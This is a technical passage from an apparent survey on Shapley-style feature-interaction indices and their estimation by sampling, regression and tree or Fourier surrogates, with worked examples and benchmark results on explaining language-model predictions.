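The scores for single features differ for another reason. An index that satisfies efficiency but scores only single features and pairs has to distribute any joint effect of three features among those scores. Shapley–Taylor assigns the whole effect to the pairs. Faith-Shap gives the pairs scores that add up to more than the effect, then offsets the excess with negative scores for the single features.

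Dhamdhere and colleagues consider such negative scores a flaw. They take a model in which each feature adds 1 when present and all three together add a further c. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, as one would expect. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, and subtracting half of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value leaves 1 − c/6. For c above 6, a feature that only ever helps thus gets a negative score. (The paper has 1 − c/3, but with that value the scores would not add up to 3 + c.)

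The negative scores do, however, make the overall fit more accurate. Adding up the Faith-Shap scores within each coalition gives −1/6 for single features, 1/6 for pairs and 1 for all three, where the true values are 0, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 1/6. With Shapley–Taylor, the pairs get 1/3 instead of 0, and the squared errors add up to 1/3. Since the −1/6 is a correction to the fit, one shouldn't read it as the effect of a feature.

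Tsai and colleagues give an example where the indices differ in sign. Eleven people are available for a task that needs at least two. A team of two or more gains 1 for each member and loses 0.1 for each pair because of friction. For a pair, Shapley–Taylor of order 2 gives +0.1, the Shapley interaction index 0 and Faith-Shap −0.091. With nobody else present, two people have a joint effect of 1.9, because neither can do the task alone. With one other person present the joint effect is −1.1, and with more it is −0.1. Only ten of the 512 possible coalitions of the other nine people have fewer than two members, but Shapley–Taylor gives those ten about a third of the weight.

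If friction subtracts 0.2 per pair, the full team achieves exactly 0 and every Shapley–Taylor score is 0. Faith-Shap still gives 0.95 per person and −0.191 per pair. Tsai and colleagues chose the example to favour their own index, and Shapley–Taylor correctly describes what two people gain by starting a team. But someone explaining a prediction usually cares how features act when many others are present, and a score that depends so heavily on the smallest coalitions is a poor guide to that.

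### When the residual is zero

The residual r_i is zero if and only if the Möbius coefficient m(T) is zero for every set T of two or more features that contains i.

To see why, write the marginal contribution of i as

Δ_i(C) = m({i}) + Σ m({i} ∪ K), over all nonempty subsets K of C

If all the coefficients in the sum are zero, feature i adds m({i}) to every coalition, so its residual is zero. If some are nonzero and T is a smallest set with a nonzero coefficient, then i adds m({i}) + m(T) to the coalition of the other members of T but m({i}) to the empty coalition, so its residual is not zero.

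The same holds for the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices if computed for sets of every size. The score of S depends only on the coefficients of sets that contain S, so one can recover every coefficient that involves i by starting from the full set and working down. The Banzhaf indices also determine the size of the residual, since they are rescaled Fourier coefficients.

Kumar and colleagues compare their residual with the Shapley–Taylor index. They state in Lemma 3 that if a set S has fewer than k members, and at least one of them has a zero residual, then the Shapley–Taylor index of S is zero. The lemma holds only for sets of at least two members, because a single feature can have a zero residual and a nonzero index. In the running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the residual of x1 is zero but its own index is 1.

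With that condition, the proof is short. Below order k the score is m(S), which is zero whenever S contains a feature that interacts with no other feature. The restriction to sets smaller than k is unnecessary, because at order k the score is a weighted sum of coefficients that are all zero for the same reason. A feature with a zero residual is exactly what Dhamdhere and colleagues call a dummy, so the lemma restates their dummy axiom and holds for all five indices.

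The converse would be that a score of zero implies a zero residual for some member of the set. Kumar and colleagues show that it fails using three players a, b and c, with

v({a}) + v({b}) = v({a, b}) and v({a}) + v({c}) = v({a, c})

For k = 3, the scores of {a, b} and {a, c} are then both zero, even if a interacts with b and c. If a adds a different amount to {b, c} than to {c}, the difference is m({a, b, c}), so all three players interact and none of their residuals is zero. The residual of the group {a, b} is also nonzero, because a and b together interact with c.

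The game that needs all three features is the simplest case. Each equation is 0 + 0 = 0. Only the full set has a nonzero score in the list of order 3, so a reader who looked only at the pairs would conclude that no features interact.

### Lists that stop at order k

Increasing k until the list contains every set would solve this problem but bring back all 2^d coefficients. With a smaller k, the list has fewer scores than the game has free values (six versus seven for three features and k = 2), so any linear index gives all zeros to some game that isn't zero everywhere. For n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, that game must contain interactions, since these indices describe additive games exactly.

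For Shapley–Taylor, the example is the game whose value is 1 when exactly two of the three features are present and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are 1 for each pair and −3 for all three, so each pair scores 1 − 3/3 = 0, and each single feature also scores 0. Yet each feature adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to either other feature alone, and −1 to the other two together. The squared norm of its residual is 7/4, more than four times as large as in the game whose value is 1 only when all three features are present.

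The other indices can give a pair a score of 0 even when its features interact. In the majority vote among three features, the coefficients are 1 for each pair and −2 for all three features together. Each pair therefore scores 1 − 2/2 = 0 under the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, n-Shapley values of order 2 and Faith-Shap of order 2. The last two are efficient and give each feature 1/3, so their output is the same as for an additive game in which each feature contributes 1/3. The squared norm of each feature's residual is 2/3 in the majority vote, but 0 in the additive game.

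The cause is the same cancellation that makes iSHAP's test for pairs give wrong results. Marichal and Mathonet show that if the third voter is present with probability p, the average joint effect of the other two is 1 − 2p. This is zero at p = 1/2 and also when averaged over all p.

A pairwise Shapley interaction index of zero doesn't always mean that two features don't interact, as the majority vote shows. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) interpret it that way in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, but their method assumes that the game is k-additive. In a k-additive game, the interaction index of every set with more than k members is zero, which is the same as having no Möbius coefficients beyond order k. If the game is 2-additive, a pair's index equals m({i, j}), so a zero does mean that the two features don't interact. A 2-additive game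 with 20 features also takes only 210 numbers to describe, instead of more than a million for a general game.

For a k-additive game, a list of order k is complete. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all equal the Möbius coefficients in this case. *TT-FSI* (2026) also notes that Faith-Shap recovers such a game exactly. The residual of i is then zero if and only if every larger set that contains i has a score of zero. The running example is 2-additive, and all three indices give 1 to x1, 2 to the pair {2, 3} and 0 to the other sets up to order 2. The Shapley interaction index also gives the pair 2, but it gives each single feature 1, so its scores add up to 5 instead of 3.

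Bordt and von Luxburg show that if a model is a sum of terms with at most k features each, all its games under the interventional value function are k-additive. For the conditional value function, the result also requires independent features. Otherwise even an additive model can produce joint effects. For example, if x1 and x2 have correlation α, the conditional game of x1 + 3·x2 contains a joint effect of −4α.

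In practice, users have no guarantee that a game is k-additive. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that Faith-Shap of order k is fully reliable for a class of models only if none of them has interactions beyond order k. Otherwise, the scores mix in higher-order interactions. For plain Shapley values, they suggest checking whether an additive model trained on the same data matches the original model's accuracy or predictions. The same idea works for higher orders. Earlier research found that additive models with at most pairwise terms often perform as well as any other model on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap when classifying birds in images. The check covers the whole dataset, so a model that passes on average may still have large higher-order interactions at the input being explained.

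One can use the residual to check how well a list of interaction scores describes a single game. Summing the list's scores within each coalition gives an approximate game g. Residuals are linear in the game, so the residual of v − g is the part of r_i that the list does not account for. In the game that needs all three features, Faith-Shap of order 2 leaves a squared norm of 1/6 out of 5/12, so it accounts for 60% of the squared norm. In the majority vote it accounts for none. One can estimate this remaining part by drawing random pairs of coalitions, as in the single-feature test, because computing g takes no further evaluations.

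Raising the order also makes the scores more sensitive to noise. The coefficient of a set of seven features combines 128 values of v. If their errors are independent and equally large, the error of the coefficient is about 11 times that of a single value. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely if they used enough data points for each value of v. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but couldn't measure it precisely with any reasonable number of points. With too few points, their estimates included lower-order interactions that the function didn't contain.

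### Choosing between them

The residual's norm is a good first measure for a single feature because it covers interactions of every order without letting them cancel. But it has no sign, and it doesn't identify which other features are involved. For example, the squared norm is 5/12 for each feature in the game that needs all three features, and also for the left glove's owner in the glove game. Yet each feature adds 0 to every coalition but one, while the owner adds 1 to every coalition but one.

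An interaction index can identify which features interact and the sign of their interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley–Taylor to a sentiment model for film reviews. In a sentence saying fans "won't be disappointed", an interaction between two words accounted for 78% of the total change in the score, which shows that the model had learned to handle negation. In a random forest that predicts house prices, most of the strong interactions had the opposite sign to the features' individual effects, so each feature partly substituted for the other. The team suspects this is because the features are correlated. A residual would have flagged the same words and features but would not have shown either pattern.

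Even if all the indices agree that an interaction is negative, their scores alone can't distinguish two features that substitute for each other from one feature that switches the other off. In the experiments in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, combining interaction scores with the attribution of the remaining features identified how a feature acts in about 90% of cases, as well as the paper's own method did. Single-feature scores are therefore worth keeping alongside pair scores.

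For most explanations, Faith-Shap is the most defensible index, because its scores add up to the prediction and fit the game as closely as scores up to the chosen order can under its weights. Shapley–Taylor suits questions about what a few features do when the rest are absent. The Banzhaf index matches the residual best because both weight all coalitions equally. If the indices give a pair different signs, the pair's joint effect depends on which other features are present, and its values at a few coalitions are more informative than any average.

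## Estimating interaction indices by sampling and regression

For 20 features, an interaction index of order 2 has 210 scores, but computing them exactly requires all 1,048,576 values of the game. With a budget of a few thousand evaluations, one can only estimate the scores, either by taking a weighted average of the sampled values or by fitting a simpler game to those values. Fitting is usually more accurate, and it provides another way to test whether a feature interacts with others.

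### Averaging over random coalitions

Permutation sampling also works for pairs of features. The Shapley interaction index of a pair is its average joint effect, given the features that come before it, over random orders in which the two features are neighbours. In an order of 20 features, only 19 of the 190 pairs are neighbours, and computing their joint effects takes 40 evaluations, so 10,000 evaluations give each pair about 25 samples. For the Shapley–Taylor index, every order gives a sample for every pair but takes 211 evaluations.

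*SHAP-IQ* makes better use of each evaluation. It rearranges the definition of an index so that the score of a set S is a single sum over all coalitions T:

score(S) = Σ_T v(T) · (−1)^|S \ T| · w(|T \ S|)

Here w(t) is the weight that the index gives to a discrete derivative when t other features are present. For a pair, the sign is plus if T contains both features or neither, and minus if it contains only one. The value v(T) appears in the sum for every S, so each evaluation of v updates every score. The method draws coalitions from a distribution P, divides each term by P(T) and averages the results. The estimates are unbiased and converge to the exact scores.

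The drawback is that individual draws are noisy. In the running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), x2 and x3 have a joint effect of 2 in every coalition, so four evaluations give it exactly. If *SHAP-IQ* estimates the Banzhaf index of this pair with all eight coalitions equally likely, each draw contributes 4·v(T) with a plus or minus sign. The eight possible contributions are 0, 4, 0, 0, −4, −4, 8 and 12, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5.3. The effects of single features cancel in a discrete derivative, but here they remain in each draw. A constant added to the game would also add noise, so *SHAP-IQ* first subtracts v(∅) from every value.

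*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by stratification, which means averaging within groups of similar coalitions. For each pair, it groups coalitions by which of the two features they contain and how many other features they contain. With 20 features, this makes 4 × 19 = 76 groups per pair. The method then combines the group averages using the weights of the index. Every coalition belongs to exactly one group for each pair, so each evaluation still updates all 190 scores. Differences in value between small and large coalitions no longer add noise, and a constant added to the game cancels out once every group has a sample.

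### How many evaluations sampling needs

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give a bound on the noise in estimates of the *SHAP-IQ* type. Suppose that one draws a coalition size uniformly and then a coalition of that size, and that no value of the game exceeds V in absolute terms. After q evaluations, the variance of the estimated Shapley interaction index for a set of k ≥ 2 features is at most of the order

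V² · d^(k−1) / q

For a single feature, log d replaces d^(k−1). With 20 features, d^(k−1) is 20 for pairs and 400 for triples. The formula in the proof gives exact factors of 58 for pairs and 395 for triples. The following numbers use these exact factors and V = 1, as for a model that predicts a probability.

| Features in the set | Variance factor | Largest standard error after 10,000 evaluations | Evaluations that guarantee a standard error of 0.01 |
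|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 0.03 | 76,000 |
| 2 | 58 | 0.08 | 577,000 |
| 3 | 395 | 0.20 | 3,954,000 |

For triples, the guarantee takes almost four times as many evaluations as the game has coalitions, so computing the full game would be cheaper.

These are worst cases. The constant game v = 1 attains the bound, although it has no interactions. Subtracting v(∅) reduces that game's variance to zero, but a game that is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for all others is unchanged by the subtraction and has almost the same variance as the original constant game.

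Much of the variance comes from a few coalitions that are rarely drawn but have large weights. For the pair {i, j}, the coalition that contains only i and j is drawn once in 3,990 draws, and its value then has a weight of 210. Together with the coalition of all the other features, it accounts for 38% of the variance factor of 58. *SHAP-IQ* and *SVARM-IQ* therefore evaluate all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes and sample only the rest. With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, 422 go to the coalitions with at most 2 or at least 18 features. The variance factors for the remaining draws fall to about 20 for pairs and 221 for triples, and the largest standard errors fall to 0.05 and 0.15. In one of its experiments, *SHAP-IQ* was more accurate without the sampled part.

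The Banzhaf interaction index is easier to estimate. If all coalitions are equally likely, the variance factor for an interaction among k features is 4^k, or 16 for pairs and 64 for triples, regardless of the total number of features. An estimated score of 0.05 after 10,000 evaluations may still be noise, whereas four evaluations are enough to prove an interaction if they show that a feature's marginal contribution differs between two coalitions.

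### Fitting a game by regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, treats the Shapley values as the unknowns of a regression. It draws coalitions from a distribution P and chooses φ_1, …, φ_d to minimise

Σ_S [μ(S)/P(S)] · (v(S) − Σ φ_i)², with μ(S) = 1/C(d − 2, |S| − 1)

where the inner sum runs over the features i in S. The φ_i must add up to v of the full coalition, with the empty coalition at 0. If the sample includes all coalitions, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In the running example, the fit is (1, 1, 1). It matches the values of {1} and {2, 3} but is off by 1 for {2}, {3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

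Regression improves on averaging because it fits the additive part of the game, which would otherwise add noise to the estimates. Only the interactions still add noise, and including terms for them removes part of it. In the running example, one extra term for {2, 3} makes the fit exact.

Extra terms require extra evaluations, because a regression needs at least as many evaluations as unknowns. The table shows the number of unknowns when the fit includes all feature sets up to a given order.

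| Features | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 385 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 6,195 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | 20,875 | 251,175 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | 4,087,975 |

In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) fit such a regression with the Shapley weights μ. With all terms up to order k, the exact solution is the Faith-Shap index of that order. They then calculate Shapley values by splitting each interaction's coefficient equally among its features and adding each share to the feature's own coefficient. They prove that this gives the true Shapley values once the sample includes all coalitions, whichever interactions the regression contains. Users can therefore include only some of the triples if the sample is too small to fit them all.

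Other methods use different unknowns:

- Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, estimate the Shapley interaction index. For pairs, they start from the additive fit and, for each coalition, subtract half the index of every pair of which it contains exactly one member. In the running example, the additive fit gives {2} the value 1, and subtracting half of the pair's index of 2 corrects it to 0. They prove that the pairwise index solves a least-squares problem of this kind, but for larger sets they have only a conjecture supported by experiments.
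- Regression on Möbius terms uses one column for each set T, with a 1 if the coalition contains all of T and a 0 otherwise. If the game is k-additive, the coefficients are its Möbius coefficients, from which one can calculate any index.
- SVAkADD, which Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier introduced in 2025, fits a k-additive game and uses its Shapley values as estimates. They proved convergence to the true Shapley values for k = 2 and k = 3, and Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved it for every k.

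*TT-FSI* computes Faith-Shap exactly. It reduces the time and memory needed for the calculation, but it still needs all 2^d values. The weights in the Faith-Shap formula depend only on the sizes of the sets, so the program can go through the features one at a time and keep two running counts instead of a table of all pairs of sets. For 20 features, such a table would take almost 9 terabytes. *TT-FSI* finishes in under 10 seconds, but if each evaluation takes a second, collecting the million values beforehand takes 12 days.

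### A test from two regressions

Shapley values miss whatever an additive model misses, which is the basis of Enouen and Liu's check for a whole dataset in *INSTASHAP*. The same idea gives a test for one feature in one game, although there seems to be no published version of it:

1. Draw coalitions with equal probability, evaluate them and set some of them aside.
2. Fit a regression with an intercept and all terms up to order k to the rest.
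3. Fit it again without the interaction terms that contain i, but keep i's own term.
4. Compare the mean squared errors of the two fits on the held-out coalitions, which are those set aside in the first step.

With 20 features, step 3 removes 19 terms at order 2 and 190 at order 3. The same evaluations serve every feature.

With enough data, the gap between the two errors is

Σ v̂(T)², over all T that contain i and have between 2 and k members

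This follows because the terms up to order k span the same functions as the Fourier terms up to order k, and leaving out the interactions of i removes exactly the Fourier terms in the sum. If the game has no interactions beyond order k, the gap is a quarter of Var Δ_i. For x2 in the running example and k = 2, the variance of the marginal contributions is 1, and the error is 0 with the interaction terms and 1/4 without them.

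This comparison can miss interactions of order higher than k. For example, in the majority vote among three features, all pairwise Fourier coefficients are 0. Both fits of order 2 therefore have the same error, 1/16, and the gap is 0 even though every feature interacts.

The error of the smaller fit gives a warning in such cases. A fit in which i has no interactions can't reproduce any of the Fourier terms that combine i with other features, so its mean squared error is at least the sum of their squares:

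Var Δ_i ≤ 4 · (error without the interaction terms of i)

This holds for any such fit, regardless of its quality or order. In the majority vote, the limit is 4/16 = 1/4, which equals the variance. A small error without the interaction terms therefore rules out a large residual, apart from sampling error in the held-out average. If both errors are large and similar, the result is inconclusive, and one needs a higher-order fit or the direct comparison of marginal contributions.

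Synthetic games in Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues' *shapiq*, a software package and benchmark, show how much low-order fits can miss. Each game consisted of a single interaction. The additive fit had an R² of 0.11 when the interaction involved four features, and −0.57 when it involved eight. (A negative R² means that the fit is worse than predicting the average.)

Missing terms can also distort the test result when they don't contain i. They act as noise in the training data, and the regression may fit part of that noise with the interaction terms of i. On average, each unnecessary term raises the held-out error by about U/n, where U is the mean square of the missing terms and n is the number of training coalitions. With U = 0.01 and n = 2,000, the 19 pairwise terms add about 0.0001. The test may therefore miss a feature whose marginal contributions have a standard deviation below 0.02.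 The unnecessary terms can also lower the error by chance and cause a false positive.

Four more evaluations can often confirm a suspected interaction. The fitted coefficients predict the coalitions to which feature i adds the most and the least, and measuring i's marginal contribution to each takes two evaluations. For x2 in the running example, these coalitions could be {3} and the empty coalition. If the two contributions differ, i interacts with other features, even if the regression used to choose the coalitions was inaccurate.

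### What OddSHAP discards

Many estimators evaluate each coalition S together with its complement, which contains all the other features. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that, with such pairs, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as a regression with all pairwise terms, provided there are enough evaluations to fit those terms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues extend this result by showing that, for every odd order k, adding the terms of order k + 1 doesn't change the estimated Shapley values.

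OddSHAP, their own method, uses this result to save unknowns. It works as follows:

1. Evaluate pairs of complementary coalitions and take half the difference in value for each pair.
2. Fit boosted decision trees to the evaluations, and use them to select the odd-order Fourier terms with the largest coefficients.
3. Fit a regression with the single features and the selected terms to the half differences.
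4. Calculate the Shapley values from the coefficients.

The regression has about one unknown for every ten evaluations. With 10,000 evaluations, including the selected interactions reduced the error by a factor of at least six compared with fitting single features alone, but selecting too many increased it again.

Taking the difference removes every term of even order. Shapley values don't depend on these terms, but the residual does. For {2} and {1, 3}, half the difference is (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 in the running example and (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 in x1 + x2 + x3. The other complementary pairs also give the same half differences in both games, so no analysis of these half differences could detect the interaction between x2 and x3.

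The discarded information is in the sums. In an additive game, every coalition and its complement satisfy

v(S) + v(complement of S) = v(∅) + v(full coalition)

In the running example, the right side is 3, but the values of {2} and {1, 3} add up to 1, which proves that the game has an interaction. A program that already evaluates complementary coalitions can check these sums without further evaluations. The check misses games whose interactions all have odd order, such as the majority vote, where every sum is 1.

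### How the methods compare

*SHAP-IQ* was more accurate than permutation sampling in the 2023 experiments that introduced it. Regression did better than SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap on a language model, but worse on artificial games with 30 features and 50 random interactions. In 2024, Muschalik and colleagues compared estimators on 100 games. Regression usually did best for explaining predictions, while stratification did best when the players were training data, because the value of a coalition then depends strongly on its size.

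The newest comparison of methods for estimating Shapley values, by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses about 100 evaluations per feature. The table shows mean squared errors for three of their eight games and each method's average rank among 11 methods.

| Method | Film reviews, 14 features | Cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
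| KernelSHAP, uniform sizes | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP, order 3 | 0.000080 | 0.000040 | not run | 3.25 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Stratified sampling (SVARM) | 0.00037 | 0.0035 | 15 | 6.75 |
| *SHAP-IQ* for single features | 0.00075 | 0.022 | 36 | 7.75 |

The regression methods have the lowest errors in all three games. A method that assumes no interactions of order five or higher had a lower error than OddSHAP on the cancer data, at 0.00000064, but on the film reviews its error was 35 times OddSHAP's. The assumption suits the cancer model's decision trees but not the language model.

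In the newest comparison of methods for estimating interaction indices, Thies and colleagues found that their own tree-based method, ProxySHAP, had the lowest errors across 54 datasets. *KernelSHAP-IQ* had previously been the most accurate method for large budgets. A plain regression on Möbius terms was competitive and sometimes beat the trees, so it remains a good choice for a game with 20 features and only low-order interactions. With hundreds of features, even the pairwise terms are too many to fit.

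## Recovering many interactions at once with surrogate models

A regression needs one unknown for every set of features that might interact. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples, too many to fit. But if the game is sparse, meaning that only a few of its Fourier coefficients (say, a hundred) are large, then those coefficients and the sets of features they belong to describe the game almost completely.

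Sparsity helps because identifying a set takes little information. There are about 8.3 trillion sets of up to five features out of 1,000, and 43 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. It is hard to get answers about one coefficient, though, because every value of the game combines all of them.

A game can be sparse in one basis and not in another. For example, a game with 20 features that equals 1 for the full coalition and 0 for all others has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, but its 1,048,576 Fourier coefficients all have the same nonzero magnitude. A joint effect of k features spreads over 2^k Fourier coefficients, so a game with such effects is sparse in the Fourier basis only if k is small.

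### Sorting coefficients into bins

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the large coefficients with methods from coding theory, which studies how to send messages over noisy channels. In the running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), we can take only the coalitions ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, with values 0, 1, 0 and 1, and compute Fourier coefficients as if x3 did not exist. Two sets that differ only in x3 have the same signs on these four coalitions, so each computed coefficient, called a bin, is the sum of the original coefficients of two such sets.

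| Sets in the bin | Sum from the four coalitions | Sum after adding x3 to each coalition |
|---|---|---|
| ∅, {3} | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| {1}, {1, 3} | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| {2}, {2, 3} | 0 | −1 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 0 |

Adding x3 to every coalition flips the sign of each coefficient whose set contains x3. The second bin stays at −1/2, which fits a single coefficient whose set does not contain x3, so the set is {1}. The third bin changes from 0 to −1. A single coefficient would keep its absolute value, so this bin must contain at least two coefficients.

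A different choice of coalitions separates them. With ∅, {3}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3} shares a bin only with {1, 3}, and their bin sums to 1/2. Switching x2 in each coalition (adding it where absent and removing it where present) changes the sum to −1/2, so the coefficient belongs to {2, 3}. Subtracting it from the third bin in the table leaves −1/2 in both columns, which identifies {2}.

With three features, this uses all eight coalitions, so it doesn't reduce the work. But the work grows very slowly with the number of features. In its largest setting, *SPEX* randomly sorts the coefficients into 256 bins three times. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bin in a given sorting, and about a 97% chance in at least one of the three.

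*SPEX* identifies the set behind a lone coefficient by switching groups of features, rather than each of 1,000 features in turn. Each resulting sign shows whether the set contains an even or odd number of the group's members. A BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, determines the groups. For sets of up to five features out of 1,000, it needs 55 groups, not far above the minimum of 43. Including the unswitched version, the total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 evaluations, compared with 31,488 for 100 features.

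In a real game, the smaller coefficients in a bin act as noise and can make some of the signs wrong. The basic decoder still finds the right set if the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in the set is at most five, so it can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair but none for a five-way interaction. Kang and co-authors had earlier tried a similar search for Möbius coefficients, but it failed in practice because the Möbius representation amplifies noise.

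### SPEX on language models

Kang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with a sentiment model, and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with a small Llama model. The features were words, or whole sentences for HotpotQA, and a placeholder replaced absent features. The table gives each surrogate's R² for predicting the game's value at 10,000 random coalitions. The last column covers regressions with all terms up to a given order, where these were feasible.

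| Input | Coefficients found | *SPEX* | Best linear fit | Best full regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | not feasible |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
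| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

For long reviews, *SPEX* predicted the game better than any linear fit, with fewer coefficients than the review has words. But this doesn't prove that the game is sparse, because the total includes only the coefficients that the method found. For the longest reviews, an average of 29% of the variance remains unexplained, and part of it may come from many small interactions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the game isn't sparse.

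Some of the interactions were easy to interpret. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Another test used an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. GPT-4o mini answered it incorrectly 92% of the time. *SPEX* found a negative four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The team took this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the original problem.

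### Fitting trees first

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of evaluations by assuming that the subsets of a large interaction also have large coefficients. They checked this on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each set with a large coefficient, they removed one feature at a time and measured the share of the resulting sets that also had large coefficients. This share averaged above 80%.

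Part of this follows automatically, because a joint effect adds to the Fourier coefficients of all subsets of its features. The check also relied on surrogates from *SPEX*, so it could not count interactions that *SPEX* had missed.

Decision trees suit this structure because they build up interactions one split at a time. *ProxySPEX* works as follows:

1. Draw coalitions with equal probability and evaluate them.
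2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the value from which features are present.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit these coefficients to the evaluations if cross-validation shows an improvement.

Step 3 needs no further evaluations. A leaf has one coefficient, which is for the empty set and equals the leaf's value. At a split on feature i, let L(T) and R(T) be the coefficients for the set T in the branches where i is absent and present, respectively. The combined tree then has the coefficient (L(T) + R(T))/2 for T and (L(T) − R(T))/2 for T with i added.

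The sum of two trees reproduces the running example exactly. The first tree splits on x1 and has the leaves 0 and 1, so its coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for {1}. The second splits on x2, predicts 0 if x2 is absent, and otherwise splits on x3 with the leaves 0 and 2. The split on x3 alone has the coefficients 1 for the empty set and −1 for {3}. Including the split on x2 changes the coefficients to 1/2 for the empty set, −1/2 for each of {2} and {3}, and 1/2 for {2, 3}. Adding the coefficients of the two trees gives all the coefficients of the game.

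Butler and colleagues compared *ProxySPEX* with *SPEX* and with the LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. They used four datasets with 60 to 512 features per input, and 4,096 to 16,384 evaluations for an input of 256 words. *ProxySPEX* predicted the games about 15% to 25% better than the LASSO, and matched the accuracy of *SPEX* with about a tenth as many evaluations. About 200 coefficients were enough on the two datasets where the team checked. Running time fell by less, by a factor of about three for the sentiment model and five for the image-captioning model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

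The features can also be parts of the model itself. In one experiment they were the 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama model, and a coalition's value was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with only the coalition's heads switched on in those layers. Evaluating 5,000 coalitions took about two and a half hours. Removing heads according to the tree surrogate left the model more accurate on other questions than removing them according to the LASSO.

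Trees do badly when the assumption about subsets fails. The team simulated this case with games that had ten five-way Fourier terms and none of lower order. Splitting on any one feature there leaves the average on both sides unchanged, so a tree that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing among features until it has already made several of the right splits.

### Reading interactions off the leaves

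ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses the same kind of surrogate but calculates the interaction indices directly from its leaves. A coalition reaches a leaf if it contains every feature in a set R, those that the path requires to be present, and none in a set L, those that it requires to be absent. If the leaf has the value c, its contribution to the Shapley interaction index of a set S is

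c · (−1)^u · a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!

Here u is the number of members of S in L, a is the number of other features in R, and b is the number of other features in L. The contribution is zero if the path doesn't contain all of S.

The leaf affects the joint effect of S only if the other features in R are already present and those in L are still absent. The fraction a!·b!/(a + b + 1)! is the probability of this when S arrives as a single player in a random order. For the Banzhaf interaction index, each of these features is present with probability 1/2, so the fraction becomes 1/2^(a+b).

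The running example also fits into a single tree, which splits on x2 first. It then splits on x1 if x2 is absent, or on x3 and then x1 if x2 is present. The last two columns give each leaf's contribution to the Shapley interaction index of a pair.

| Present (R) | Absent (L) | Value | Pair {2, 3} | Pair {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| x2 | x1, x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
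| x1, x2 | x3 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | x1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | none | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Total | | | 2 | 0 |

In the fourth row, for example, x3 is in L, so the contribution to {2, 3} is negative. The only other feature on the path, x1, must come before the pair, which happens with probability 1/2. The totals are correct because x2 and x3 have a joint effect of 2 and x1 interacts with nothing.

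For one set of features, the calculation takes a single pass over the trees. The Fourier route can produce up to 4^h coefficients for a tree of depth h, or 65,536 at depth 8. On nine datasets, the leaf formula was usually 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier route, but the Fourier route was slightly faster in some cases with trees of depth 3.

### Correcting the surrogate's errors

Even if the leaf formula is exact, it gives the interactions of the surrogate, not those of the game. ProxySHAP can correct for the difference by using an idea that Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) introduced for single features in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. Interaction indices are linear, so for a surrogate g,

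index of v = index of g + index of (v − g)

The last term is the index of the surrogate's errors. A sampling estimator like *SHAP-IQ* can estimate it from the coalitions already evaluated, and this estimate adds less noise when the errors are smaller.

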